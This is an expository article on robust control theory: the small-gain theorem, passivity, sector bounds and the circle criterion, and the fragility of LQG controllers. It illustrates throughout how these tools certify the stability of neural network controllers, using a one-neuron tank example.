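# Robust control theory and the small-gain theorem as tools for certifying learned controllers

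## Feedback, model error and what a stability certificate proves

Robust control theory is the branch of control engineering that deals with errors in models. Engineers design controllers for aircraft, vehicles and heating systems using mathematical models, which never match the physical system exactly. Robust control provides methods for proving that a design still works on every system within a stated distance of the model. The field took shape from the late 1970s and drew on the small-gain theorem of 1966. Researchers now apply robust control methods to neural network controllers, whose parameters come from training rather than an engineer's calculation. A proof about such a controller has to cover both the network and the machine it controls, because the danger comes from how the two interact.

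Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, define feedback as a connection of two or more systems in which each influences the other. An early example in the book is the centrifugal governor of the 1780s. As a steam engine speeds up, spinning balls on its shaft swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows and the balls drop back, which keeps the speed roughly constant whatever the load. Such feedback makes a machine less sensitive to disturbances and to variation in its own parts, but badly chosen feedback can cause oscillation or runaway behaviour in a system that was stable by itself. Because cause and effect are circular in a feedback loop, intuition about its behaviour is often wrong, so Åström and Murray argue that feedback systems need formal methods.

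### A loop with one neuron

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. The controller is the device or program that reads measurements from the plant and computes an action, using a rule called the control law. The plant's state is the list of current values needed to predict what it will do next, given the actions still to come. For a car, these might be position, heading and speed.

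A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show most of what matters. Let x(t) be the distance of a tank's temperature from its target at time step t, and let u(t) be the heating or cooling that the controller applies. The plant obeys

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t).

With no action at all, half of any deviation disappears at each step. The controller is

u(t) = −k tanh(x(t)),

where k is a positive number and tanh is an S-shaped function: close to x when x is small, and level at +1 or −1 when x is large. The controller pushes against the deviation, with a force that can never exceed k.

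This control law is a neural network, though a very small one. A feedforward network alternates two operations. First it applies a linear map, which multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of offsets called biases. Then it passes each resulting number separately through a fixed scalar function, the activation function. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the network in this way:

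h₀ = x, h₁ = φ(W₁h₀ + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on through the layers,

with one last linear map from the final layer to the action u. The function φ may be tanh, or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each scalar activation is one neuron. The tank's controller has one layer and one neuron, an incoming weight of 1, an outgoing weight of −k and no biases. Training would consist of choosing k.

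### Where the loop stops being stable

Substituting the controller into the plant equation gives the closed loop, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − k tanh(x(t)). The target x = 0 is an equilibrium, meaning that the state stays there if nothing disturbs it. Here, an equilibrium is stable if the state returns to it after a disturbance.

Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, and so the loop behaves like

x(t+1) = (0.5 − k)x(t).

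Each step multiplies the deviation by 0.5 − k. With k = 1 the factor is −0.5, so the state changes sign and halves. With k = 2 the factor is −1.5, and a small deviation grows. Starting from x = 0.1, the state goes to −0.149, then 0.222, then −0.326. For positive k, the factor stays between −1 and 1 only when k is below 1.5, so the loop is locally unstable for every k above 1.5.

That argument covers small deviations only. For large ones, divide the loop equation by x(t):

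x(t+1)/x(t) = 0.5 − k·tanh(x(t))/x(t).

The fraction tanh(x)/x lies between 0 and 1 for every nonzero x. If k is positive and below 1.5, the right-hand side therefore lies strictly between −1 and 0.5, and the deviation shrinks at every step from every starting state. The loop's true stability limit is k = 1.5. If a general-purpose test can prove stability only up to some smaller k, the difference between that k and 1.5 is the test's conservatism.

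Above the limit, the state stays bounded because the action can never exceed k in size and the plant itself keeps halving the state. With k = 2, the temperature swings forever between about +1.03 and −1.03. Whether this counts as unstable depends on the definition. Åström and Murray describe stability as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors, by which this loop is stable. Scherer warns in *Theory of Robust Control*, the lecture notes of a course at Stuttgart, that "bounded inputs give bounded outputs" and "inputs of finite energy give outputs of finite energy" are the same property for a linear system but need not be for a nonlinear one. At k = 2, one small knock starts an oscillation that never ends, so an input of finite energy produces an output of infinite energy. A neural network makes the loop nonlinear, so anyone who calls such a loop "stable" has to say which property they mean.

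### Energy, gain and frequency response

Scherer treats a system as a map that takes a whole input signal, past to future, and returns a whole output signal. Measuring such a map requires a way to measure the size of a signal. Scherer uses its energy, which he defines as the square root of the sum of its squared values over all time (or of their integral, if time is continuous). Physicists usually leave out the square root. By Scherer's definition, the signal 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... has an energy of about 1.155, because its squares add up to 4/3.

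The gain of a system that starts from rest is the smallest upper bound on the ratio of output size to input size over all nonzero inputs, where size is the square root of a signal's energy. If the tank, without its controller, receives a single pulse of size 1, its state runs through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which gives a ratio of 1.155. A constant input gives a larger ratio because the state climbs towards twice the input. An input of 1 held for 100 steps gives 1.987. Longer inputs bring the ratio closer to 2 but never reach it, and the gain of this plant is 2.

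The gain can be found without trying every input. When a stable linear system receives a steady sine wave, its output settles to a sine wave of the same frequency but a different amplitude. The frequency response gives the amplification at each frequency. For the tank it is 1/√(1.25 − cos ω), where ω is the angle by which the wave advances per step. This equals 2 for a constant input (ω = 0) and 0.67 for an input that flips sign every step (ω = π). The system's gain is the highest point of this curve, called the H-infinity norm. When each signal value is a list of numbers, the frequency response at each frequency is a matrix, and the amplification is its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch a vector.

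The controller is nonlinear, so it has no frequency response, but it also has a gain, which is k. Since tanh(x) is never larger in size than x, the action never has more than k times the energy of the measurement, and the ratio gets arbitrarily close to k for very small signals. The small-gain theorem uses only the loop's two gains, 2 and k.

### A quantity that must fall

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed another way to prove stability around 1890. His method uses a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. In a mechanical system with friction, the stored energy is often such a function. If V keeps falling towards zero, the state must approach the equilibrium.

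For the one-neuron loop, we can use V(x) = x². With k = 1, the ratio of successive states lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so each step cuts V to a quarter of its value or less. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) states the general condition for a plant in feedback with a network as V(next state) ≤ ρV(state), with a rate ρ between 0 and 1. Here ρ is 0.25. The condition covers only one step, but we can apply it again at each new state, so it establishes the behaviour for all time without simulation.

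With several state variables the choice of V takes some care. Chain two copies of the uncontrolled tank so that the second feeds the first:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t).

The pair is stable, but x₁² + x₂² is the wrong function to prove it with. From the state (0, 1) the next state is (1, 0.5), and the sum of squares rises from 1 to 1.25. Giving the second variable more weight, V = x₁² + px₂², repairs the proof. The change in V over one step is itself a quadratic expression in the state, with the matrix

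| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 − 0.75p |

and V falls from every nonzero state exactly when this matrix is negative definite, which means that the quadratic expression is negative for every nonzero state. A short calculation gives p > 16/9, so p = 2 works. The failure at p = 1 showed nothing about the system, only that the first guess at V was poor.

The unknown p enters the matrix linearly, and this makes the condition a linear matrix inequality (LMI). In Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, the general form is

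F₀ + y₁F₁ + ... + yₘFₘ > 0,

where the F's are given symmetric matrices, the y's are the unknowns, and "> 0" means positive definite. (Reversing the signs turns the tank example into this form.) A semidefinite program (SDP) asks for more than some solution. It asks for the one that makes a linear cost as small as possible, subject to an LMI. Bounding a linear system's gain is a problem of this sort: the unknowns are the weights in V and the bound itself, and the program minimises the bound.

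Computers can solve these problems because the solutions form a convex set. If p = 2 and p = 3 both satisfy the inequality, so does every value between them, and a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Boyd and colleagues explain the simplest method, the ellipsoid algorithm, which starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a solution and tests its centre. If the centre fails, some vector v makes vᵀFv zero or negative there, and because F is linear in the unknowns, the same v rules out every point on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm discards that half, finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest and repeats the test. With m unknowns, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(−1/(2m)) per step, so the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Interior-point methods, which Nesterov and Nemirovskii extended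 to LMIs in 1988, are much faster in practice. They move through the inside of the solution set, guided by a penalty that becomes infinite at its edge. An LMI can still be too large to solve, and a network with many neurons produces large ones.

### Model error, tests and certificates

So far the number 0.5 in the tank model has been exact. In a real tank it would come from measurements and would change as the insulation aged or the liquid level fell. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a model as a nominal part together with components that represent what the nominal part leaves out or gets wrong. The simplest such component for the tank is an uncertain coefficient a, which replaces 0.5 and is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

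Suppose someone trains the controller on the nominal model, a = 0.5, and rewards it for removing large deviations quickly. From x = 10, a controller with k = 0.5 needs three steps to bring the deviation down to 0.40, while one with k = 1.4 needs two. Training would favour the larger k, and the loop is stable on the nominal model because 1.4 is below 1.5. But near zero the loop multiplies deviations by a − k. If the real tank has a = 0.3, that factor is −1.1, and the temperature ends up oscillating between about +0.48 and −0.48.

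Simulation might have caught this failure. The loop with k = 1.4 fails only for a below 0.4, a quarter of the range, so a few dozen runs with random values of a and random starting states would almost surely include a failing case. A smaller test could miss it, since every run would settle if the values drawn were 0.45, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. In a system with ten uncertain parameters, the failing region may be a far smaller share of the whole, and no number of successful runs rules it out, because they check only the sampled cases. Yin and colleagues likewise write that Monte Carlo simulation can be used to investigate stability but lacks formal guarantees.

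A certificate covers every case in a stated set. Take k = 1.2 and V(x) = x² again. The ratio of successive states is a − 1.2·tanh(x)/x, which lies between −0.9 and 0.7 for every a from 0.3 to 0.7 and every nonzero x. So V falls to 81 per cent of its value or less at each step, even if a drifts within its range while the tank is running. Anyone can check this proof using the controller's finished weights, without understanding how it was trained, which is much of the appeal for trained controllers. The certificate guarantees nothing outside the stated set, and a tank with a = 0.1 oscillates under the same controller.

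Current work uses tests and certificates together. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) define the desired property for every uncertainty in a given class, every starting state in a region and every disturbance up to a given size. During training, they search for points where the required inequality fails and adjust the controller to remove these counterexamples. This search is a test and cannot prove that no counterexamples remain, so after training a separate program computes a lower bound on the relevant expression over a whole box of states, disturbances and uncertain signals. If the bound is positive, the expression is positive at every point in the box, including points the search did not check.

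Robust control must then determine whether a loop stays stable for every plant near the model on which its controller was trained. With one neuron and one state variable, this can be worked out by hand, because a single ratio, tanh(x)/x, captures the network's nonlinearity. A network with thousands of neurons has thousands of these ratios, which vary at the same time and affect one another through the layers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. An analyst can keep the detail and solve a semidefinite program (SDP) that grows with the total number of neurons, or replace the whole network with a single number, its gain, and accept a proof that may certify much less robustness than the loop actually has.

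## The 1960s: the small-gain theorem and sector conditions

Well before 1960, engineers could decide exactly whether a linear loop was stable. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, in *Input–Output Stability*, trace the methods to Bell Labs, where H. S. Black developed the electronic feedback amplifier in 1927 and H. Nyquist and H. W. Bode built design tools for linear loops in the 1930s and 1940s. Nyquist's test needs only frequency responses. An engineer multiplies the responses of the plant and controller at each frequency, plots the products as a curve in the complex plane, and checks whether the curve encircles the point −1. If the plant and controller are each stable on their own, a loop with negative feedback is stable exactly when the curve does not encircle −1.

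One example is the tank with the linear controller u = −kx in place of the neuron. Engineers write this plant as 1/(z − 0.5), where z stands for a shift of one time step, and setting z = e^(iω) gives its frequency response. The response traces a circle that crosses the real axis at 2, for constant signals, and at −2/3, for signals that flip sign every step. Multiplying by k scales the circle, which reaches −1 when k = 1.5, the same limit that the direct calculation gave.

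The test had practical advantages over Lyapunov's method. Sandberg (1964), in *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems*, pointed out that engineers can also use the Nyquist curve to see how to improve a loop, and can draw it from measurements when a system is too complicated to model. He added that Lyapunov's techniques had not produced a definitive theory for even the simplest interesting loops with a time-varying nonlinear element.

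Nyquist's test does not apply to such loops, because a nonlinear element has no frequency response. A 1984 history of the Bell System, quoted by the bookseller Livre Rare Book, describes what most users of linear theory did instead: they studied small deviations only, or they treated the nonlinearity itself as a small disturbance. A third idea is to replace the nonlinear element by the ratio of its output to its input, which is a gain that varies with time, and to check that the loop is stable for every constant value of that gain. With one state variable this works. With two it can fail badly, as in the loop

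x(t+1) = θ(t)x(t) − 0.8x(t−1).

For any constant θ between −1.8 and 1.8, this loop is stable. But if θ alternates between +1 and −1, the state soon grows by a factor of about 2.3 every two steps. Any stability test for nonlinear loops has to rule out this kind of growth, which occurs when the gain varies in sync with the state.

### The theorem and its proof

George Zames developed such a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial article by his friends, traces the work to his doctoral thesis, which applied functional analysis to feedback. Functional analysis treats a whole signal as a single point in a space, so a system becomes a map from points to points. Theorem 1 of *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) states that the closed loop is bounded if the open-loop gain is less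 than one. Irwin Sandberg reached similar results at Bell Labs, and the July 1964 issue of the Bell System Technical Journal lists two of his papers on the subject. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit those papers with small-gain conditions two years before Zames's.

For the proof, call the two parts of the loop H₁ and H₂, with gains γ₁ and γ₂. Disturbances d₁ and d₂ enter at their inputs:

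e₁ = d₁ + y₂, y₁ = H₁(e₁)

e₂ = d₂ + y₁, y₂ = H₂(e₂)

In the tank, H₁ is the plant and H₂ is the controller, including its minus sign. The notation ‖x‖_T means the size of a signal x truncated at time T, with everything after T set to zero. A physical system is causal, so its output up to time T depends only on its input up to time T. The gain bounds therefore hold for truncated signals too, and ‖y₁‖_T is at most γ₁‖e₁‖_T.

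The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

‖e₁‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + γ₂‖e₂‖_T

‖e₂‖_T ≤ ‖d₂‖_T + γ₁‖e₁‖_T.

Putting the second line into the first gives

‖e₁‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + γ₂‖d₂‖_T + γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖_T,

and moving the last term to the left gives

‖e₁‖_T ≤ (‖d₁‖_T + γ₂‖d₂‖_T) / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

The final division is valid only if γ₁γ₂ is below one, which is the small-gain condition. If the disturbances have finite energy, the right-hand side stays below a fixed number for all T, so the whole signal e₁ also has finite energy. The same argument applies to e₂ and the two outputs.

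The proof needs truncation because assuming that e₁ has finite energy would assume the conclusion. If its energy were infinite, both sides of the third inequality would be infinite, and subtraction would not give a bound. Up to a finite time T, every term is finite, so the subtraction is valid.

The proof also assumes that the loop equations have a solution. Teel and colleagues give a counterexample in which H₁ and H₂ both output their input unchanged, so the equations can hold only when d₁ + d₂ = 0. The tank avoids this problem because its plant takes one step to respond, so each value follows from earlier ones. Zames had studied the question separately, and *The Legacy of George Zames* credits him with showing that some form of delay or attenuation keeps feedback models free of such paradoxes.

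The theorem concerns systems that start from rest, but it also applies here to a tank that starts away from its target temperature. A starting deviation of 3 is equivalent to a single pulse of size 3 applied to the plant one step earlier. The pulse has finite energy, so under the small-gain condition the temperature signal has finite energy too. The squares of its values therefore have a finite sum, so the values must approach zero and the tank returns to its target.

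The argument does not require H₁ and H₂ to be linear or time-invariant, and it uses no knowledge of what is inside them. Zames remarked at the end of Part I that "only coarse information about a system" might be enough to judge its qualitative behaviour.

Teel and colleagues work through a common problem in controller design. Someone designs a control law, possibly nonlinear, as if the actuator delivered each command instantly, but the real actuator lags by an amount proportional to a small number ε. The error between the command and what the actuator delivers depends on how fast the command changes, and the gain from that rate of change to the error is εγ₂. The rest of the loop turns the error back into changes of the command, with gain γ₁. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability for every ε below 1/(γ₁γ₂). The proof requires the loop with an ideal actuator to settle exponentially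 fast. It also requires the plant and controller to have bounded slopes, which a tanh network has.

Zames also proved versions of these results for continuity rather than boundedness by comparing two solutions of the same loop instead of measuring one. Researchers later used this incremental form to test deep networks.

### Why the plain test stops at 0.5

With the tank's gains of 2 and k, the small-gain condition is 2k < 1, so the theorem proves stability only for k below 0.5, a third of the true limit.

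The theorem's bound on signal size is also loose. With k = 0.4 the gain product is 0.8, so the plant's input is at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the size of a disturbance added there, and the temperature signal is at most 10 times that size. The smallest valid bound on the temperature signal is 2 times the disturbance. Each deviation in this loop shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.5 of its value before the next disturbance arrives, so the loop never amplifies more than the uncontrolled tank does. Very large disturbances keep the controller at its maximum and bring the amplification arbitrarily close to 2.

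Both gaps exist because a gain measures size but not sign or timing. Reversing the controller's sign, so that u = +k tanh(x), makes it push the temperature further from its target but leaves the gains at 2 and k. Near zero, this loop multiplies deviations by 0.5 + k, so it is unstable for every k above 0.5. With k = 1, the temperature settles about 1.9 above or below its target. The small-gain limit is therefore exact for the reversed controller. Because the two loops have identical gains, no test that uses only gains can give the original controller a higher limit.

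The number 1.5 comes from the timing of the controller's corrections. The plant amplifies constant signals most, by a factor of 2, but the correct controller opposes a constant deviation. It reinforces the deviation only when the signal flips sign at every step, because the plant's one-step delay then makes each correction arrive just as the deviation has changed sign. At that frequency the plant's gain is only 2/3, so k must reach 1.5 for their product to equal one.

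### Passivity

Zames's Theorem 3 uses the sign of the inner product of a system's input and output. The inner product of two signals u and y, written ⟨u, y⟩, is the sum over time of u(t)y(t), or the integral in continuous time. A system is passive if the inner product of its input and output, taken up to any time T, is never negative. The name comes from circuits. If u is the voltage across a component and y is the current through it, the inner product is the energy the component has absorbed. A resistor, or a capacitor that starts uncharged, cannot give out more energy than it has taken in.

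Suppose that H₁ absorbs at least ε times the squared size of its output, that H₂ is passive, and that they form a negative feedback loop, with e₁ = d − y₂ and e₂ = y₁. Then, up to any time T,

⟨d, y₁⟩ = ⟨e₁, y₁⟩ + ⟨y₂, y₁⟩ ≥ ε‖y₁‖².

The term ⟨y₂, y₁⟩ is the energy that H₂ absorbs, so the inequality still holds without it. The left-hand side is at most ‖d‖‖y₁‖, and dividing by ‖y₁‖ gives ‖y₁‖ ≤ ‖d‖/ε. The gain of H₂ does not appear in this bound, so it can be arbitrarily large. The full theorem also covers a disturbance at H₂'s input, under slightly stronger assumptions. Zames's version requires one of the two systems to be strongly positive and to have finite gain.

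A mass on a damped spring shows how the passivity argument differs from small gain. Megretski (2004), in *Analysis of Uncertain Systems*, considers a plant with transfer function s/(s² + s + 1), which can describe the map from the force on the mass to its velocity. The plant's gain is 1, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for constant feedback gains below 1. The passivity argument shows that the loop is stable under negative feedback of any strength, because the damper dissipates energy and the velocity feedback can only dissipate more. Teel and colleagues extend this reasoning to a broad class of mechanical systems with friction.

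The tank is not passive. Its response to a signal that alternates in sign is −2/3 of that signal, so the inner product of input and output is negative. Most plants that a computer controls in discrete steps have a similar delay, so passivity alone is rarely enough to prove such a loop stable.

### Sector bounds and the circle criterion

Between the bare size of an element and the bare sign of its energy lies a more flexible description. A function φ lies in the sector [a, b] if its graph stays between the lines y = ax and y = bx. An equivalent condition is

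(φ(x) − ax)(φ(x) − bx) ≤ 0 for every x,

because a number between two others exceeds one of them and falls short of the other. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1], and the tank's k tanh(x) lies in [0, k]. Zames (1966), in Part II of the same paper, summed this product over time, so that the definition also covers elements with memory. Sandberg used sector bounds of the same kind for elements that change with time.

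A sector bound becomes a small-gain problem through a loop transformation. Let c = (a + b)/2 be the slope of the line through the middle of the sector and r = (b − a)/2 half its width. Split the nonlinear element into

φ(x) = cx + ψ(x),

where the remainder ψ(x) is never larger in size than r|x|. The term cx is linear, so move it into the plant. The loop's signals do not change, but it now consists of a different plant, G/(1 + cG), and a remainder with gain at most r. If the new plant is stable, the small-gain theorem requires

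r·|G/(1 + cG)| < 1 at every frequency,

which rearranges to |1/G + c| > r.

The values of 1/G must stay outside a circle centred at −c with radius r. When a is positive, this means that the frequency response of G must avoid a disc whose edge crosses the real axis at −1/a and −1/b. This is the circle criterion. If a and b are equal, the disc shrinks to a point and the condition becomes Nyquist's. If a = 0, the disc becomes the half-plane to the left of −1/b. A frequency response that stays to the right of that line makes G + 1/b passive, so the circle criterion includes a passivity test as well as a small-gain test. Falb, Freedman and Zames, in *Input-Output Stability*, proved a general version that includes discrete time, with a and b positive.

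For the tank, the sector [0, k] has centre slope k/2 and half-width k/2. Moving (k/2)x into the plant gives

x(t+1) = (0.5 − k/2)x(t) − ψ(x(t)).

A plant of the form x(t+1) = αx(t) + u(t) has gain 1/(1 − |α|), so the new plant has gain 1/(1 − |0.5 − k/2|). The remainder has gain k/2.

| k | Plain gain product, 2k | Gain of shifted plant | Gain of remainder | Shifted gain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
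| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.43 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

The shifted product is below one for every positive k below 1.5, so the same theorem now proves stability for every positive k at which the loop is stable. The bound on the signals also improves. At k = 0.4, a disturbance at the plant's input produces a temperature signal at most 1.43/(1 − 0.29), or 2, times its size, which matches the true gain. Only the description of the neuron has changed, from "an element of gain k" to "an element between 0 and k", which excludes the controller with the wrong sign.

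The proof holds for every function in the sector, including k times a ReLU, and for a controller whose gain drifts between 0 and k while the tank runs. The sector also includes the linear controller −kx, which fails at k = 1.5, so no test based only on the sector could allow a larger k. For tanh, this limit is exact, because tanh has a slope of 1 at zero and the controller therefore behaves there like the linear one, which is the worst case.

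Loop transformations can also help when the small-gain theorem does not apply directly. Teel and colleagues take the plant 175/((s − 1)(s + 4)²), which is unstable and so has no finite gain. Feeding back a suitable multiple of its output stabilises it, and the circle criterion then applies. They fit a disc centred at −8.1 with radius 2.2 inside the plant's Nyquist curve. The disc spans −10.3 to −5.9, which corresponds to a sector from about 0.097 to 0.169. (Their chapter prints 0.214 to 0.372, but those figures match neither the disc nor the chapter's own formula.) Every constant feedback gain between 0.091 and 0.411 stabilises this plant. Different discs certify different sectors, but no single disc can certify that whole range, because the Nyquist curve is too narrow to hold one that wide.

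Some of that shortfall may be real, since a time-varying gain can destabilise a loop that tolerates each constant value. Some may be conservatism, because the gain of a fixed function such as tanh cannot vary arbitrarily. Part II of Zames's paper uses this extra knowledge by multiplying the linear part's frequency response by a factor called a multiplier, which in effect shrinks the region that the response must avoid. Zames obtained improved conditions for elements that do not change with time, including a condition that Vasile Popov had found earlier, and for those that also have a restricted slope. The slope-restricted case led to the Zames–Falb multipliers, which became important for neural networks much later.

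### When small gain is also necessary

For one known loop, the small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, as the tank example shows. When part of the loop is unknown, the condition is also necessary for guaranteeing stability. Let G be a stable, linear, time-invariant plant with gain γ, and let Δ be an uncertainty block known only to be stable with gain at most r. The loop is stable for every such Δ if and only if γr is below one.

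The "if" half is the small-gain theorem. For the "only if" half, suppose that γr is one or more. At the frequency where G amplifies most, some Δ exactly undoes G, returning each wave at its original size and in step, so a wave at that frequency travels round the loop forever. This Δ needs a gain of only 1/γ, which is at most r, so it is in the permitted set. For the tank, G amplifies constant signals most, and Δ is multiplication by +0.5. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5x(t), so any deviation stays constant.

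When the peak lies at another frequency, Δ must also shift the wave in time. An example is the two-step loop from the start of this section, with θ(t)x(t) replaced by an unknown Δ acting on x. The rest of the loop is the plant x(t+1) = −0.8x(t−1) + u(t), whose gain of 5 is reached by waves that repeat every four steps. The small-gain theorem therefore guarantees stability for any Δ with gain below 0.2. A Δ that waits one step and multiplies by −0.2 turns the loop into x(t+1) = −x(t−1), which oscillates forever. A gain θ(t) that alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 also produces a lasting oscillation. The limit of 0.2 is thus exact for a block that may contain delays or vary with time, though it is much stricter than the limit of 1.8 for constant gains.

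Megretski notes that when signals have several components, the smallest matrix Δ that can make the loop equations singular has size one divided by the largest singular value of G. To reach that limit, Δ must be free to map G's most amplified output back to the direction of the input that produced it.

*The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* (Shamma, 1991) extended the converse beyond linear time-invariant plants. It gave necessary and sufficient conditions for nonlinear plants with nonlinear, time-varying uncertainty, and for linear time-varying plants with linear time-varying uncertainty. These conditions use an "asymptotic gain", defined for systems with fading memory, in which the influence of old inputs dies away. Ordinary gain is unsuitable because a plant that amplifies strongly for its first hundred steps and weakly ever after can have a large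 gain even though no small uncertainty could sustain a growing signal. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) later proved a converse for linear time-varying systems in feedback with nonlinear ones.

The passivity theorem also has a converse, motivated by robotics, where a robot arm may touch objects that its designer knows only to be passive. In *Converse passivity theorems* (2017), Khong and van der Schaft show that a system that is stable in feedback with every passive system must itself be passive. The exact statement depends on how strictly the unknown system absorbs energy. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) shows that the known system is stable in feedback with every input strictly passive system, meaning one that absorbs at least a fixed multiple of its input's energy, if and only if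 the known system is passive. The known system need not dissipate energy, so one that swaps two signals and reverses the sign of one still meets the condition, although it absorbs no energy.

These converses show that the small-gain test is conservative when it covers more systems than the engineer needs to consider. The limit of k = 0.5 for the tank is exact for the set of all controllers of gain k, including those that push the wrong way. A better limit requires a more precise description of the unknown part. A sector is precise enough for a single neuron. For a machine with errors in several separate components, a bound on their combined size also allows an error in one component to feed into another, which may be physically impossible. Megretski warns that small gain becomes excessively conservative when it leaves out structural information of this sort that the engineer has.

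## The 1970s to 1981: fragile optimal controllers and the modelling of uncertainty

For about ten years the small-gain theorem had little effect on the design of linear controllers. Safonov and Fan recall that in 1975 control theorists still thought of it as an "exotic plaything" for specialists in nonlinear systems. University research had turned to optimal control, which finds the best controller for a given model on the assumption that the model is correct.

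### Why engineers trusted optimal control

The simplest optimal controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). An engineer chooses two weighting matrices, Q and R, and the regulator minimises the total cost

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

where x is the plant's state and u is the control action. The first term penalises deviations and the second penalises effort. For a linear plant the best control law is u = −gx, where the gains g are constants that a computer finds by solving a matrix equation.

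This controller tolerates large model errors as measured by two classical quantities, the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the largest phase shift, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate at unchanged gain. Both can be read from the Nyquist curve L, because the curve passes through −1 when the loop is on the edge of instability.

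Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, trace the guarantee to an inequality that Rudolf Kalman proved for regulators with one input:

|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

The curve therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1, which covers the real axis from −2 to 0. A crossing at −2 or further left reaches −1 only if the gain falls to half or less, and no increase in gain can bring any crossing to −1. Wherever L has size 1, the curve is also at least 60 degrees away from −1. An LQR loop thus tolerates any increase in gain, any reduction of less than half, and phase shifts of up to 60 degrees. Work at MIT in 1975 and 1976 extended these margins to several inputs whose gains, or whose phases, all change together. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that this extension requires R to be diagonal, and give an example with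 a non-diagonal R in which the margins can be arbitrarily small.

The regulator needs a measurement of every state, which is rarely available. A Kalman filter estimates the states by running a copy of the model alongside the plant and correcting it in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. Applying the LQR gains to these estimates gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, named after the Gaussian noise the theory assumes. If the model and noise statistics are right, this controller has the lowest average cost of any that uses the same measurements.

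### The F-8C and the Trident

Two design studies damaged confidence in LQG. According to Safonov and Fan, a paper on the F-8C Crusader aircraft disappointed its own authors, who reported "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need to modify the design by common sense. The other study was classified and concerned the Trident submarine. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the LQG controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly.

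Lehtomaki and colleagues give a more specific account of trouble with the Trident's automatic depth control. One of two actuators saturated, meaning that it reached its output limit, and the loop became unstable. Saturation acts like a fall in gain, because the actuator delivers a shrinking fraction of the commanded output. That fraction can drop below one half, and then even the LQR guarantee no longer applies. These accounts are short and second-hand, though Michael Athans, who co-wrote the paper with Lehtomaki, was a consultant on the classified study.

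### Doyle's counterexample

Nobody had yet shown whether the LQR margins survive when a Kalman filter supplies the state. The entire abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." The proof is a plant with two states:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v.

A prime marks a rate of change, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The number m is the plant's gain, which is 1 in the model. The optimal controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

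The optimal action is −f times the sum of the two state estimates, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the prediction error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the controller can measure both states, the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1. The loop is stable when both roots have negative real parts, which happens when mf is above 2. With q = 60, f is 10, so the loop is stable for every plant gain m above 0.2.

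With the filter included, the polynomial has degree four. Its two lowest coefficients are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df, multiplying s, and

1 + (1 − m)df, the constant term.

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive, so the constant term gives

m < 1 + 1/(df).

For q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, and the limit is 1.01. If the plant's gain is 1 per cent higher than the model's, the loop is no longer stable. The full stability test for the polynomial also gives a lower limit, so that the loop tolerates only a narrow band of gains:

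| q = σ | f = d | Stable gains, both states measured | Stable gains, Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 | above 0.50 | 0.924 to 1.0625 |
| 60 | 10 | above 0.20 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 1000 | 33.7 | above 0.06 | 0.973 to 1.0009 |

As q and σ grow, the loop with full measurement tolerates a wider range of gains, while the optimal loop with a filter tolerates a narrower range. The Nyquist curve of the loop with a filter starts at −df/(1 + df), its value for constant signals. With f = d = 10 this is −0.990, so the curve passes within 0.01 of −1. The cost does not penalize this, because it is calculated with m equal to exactly 1.

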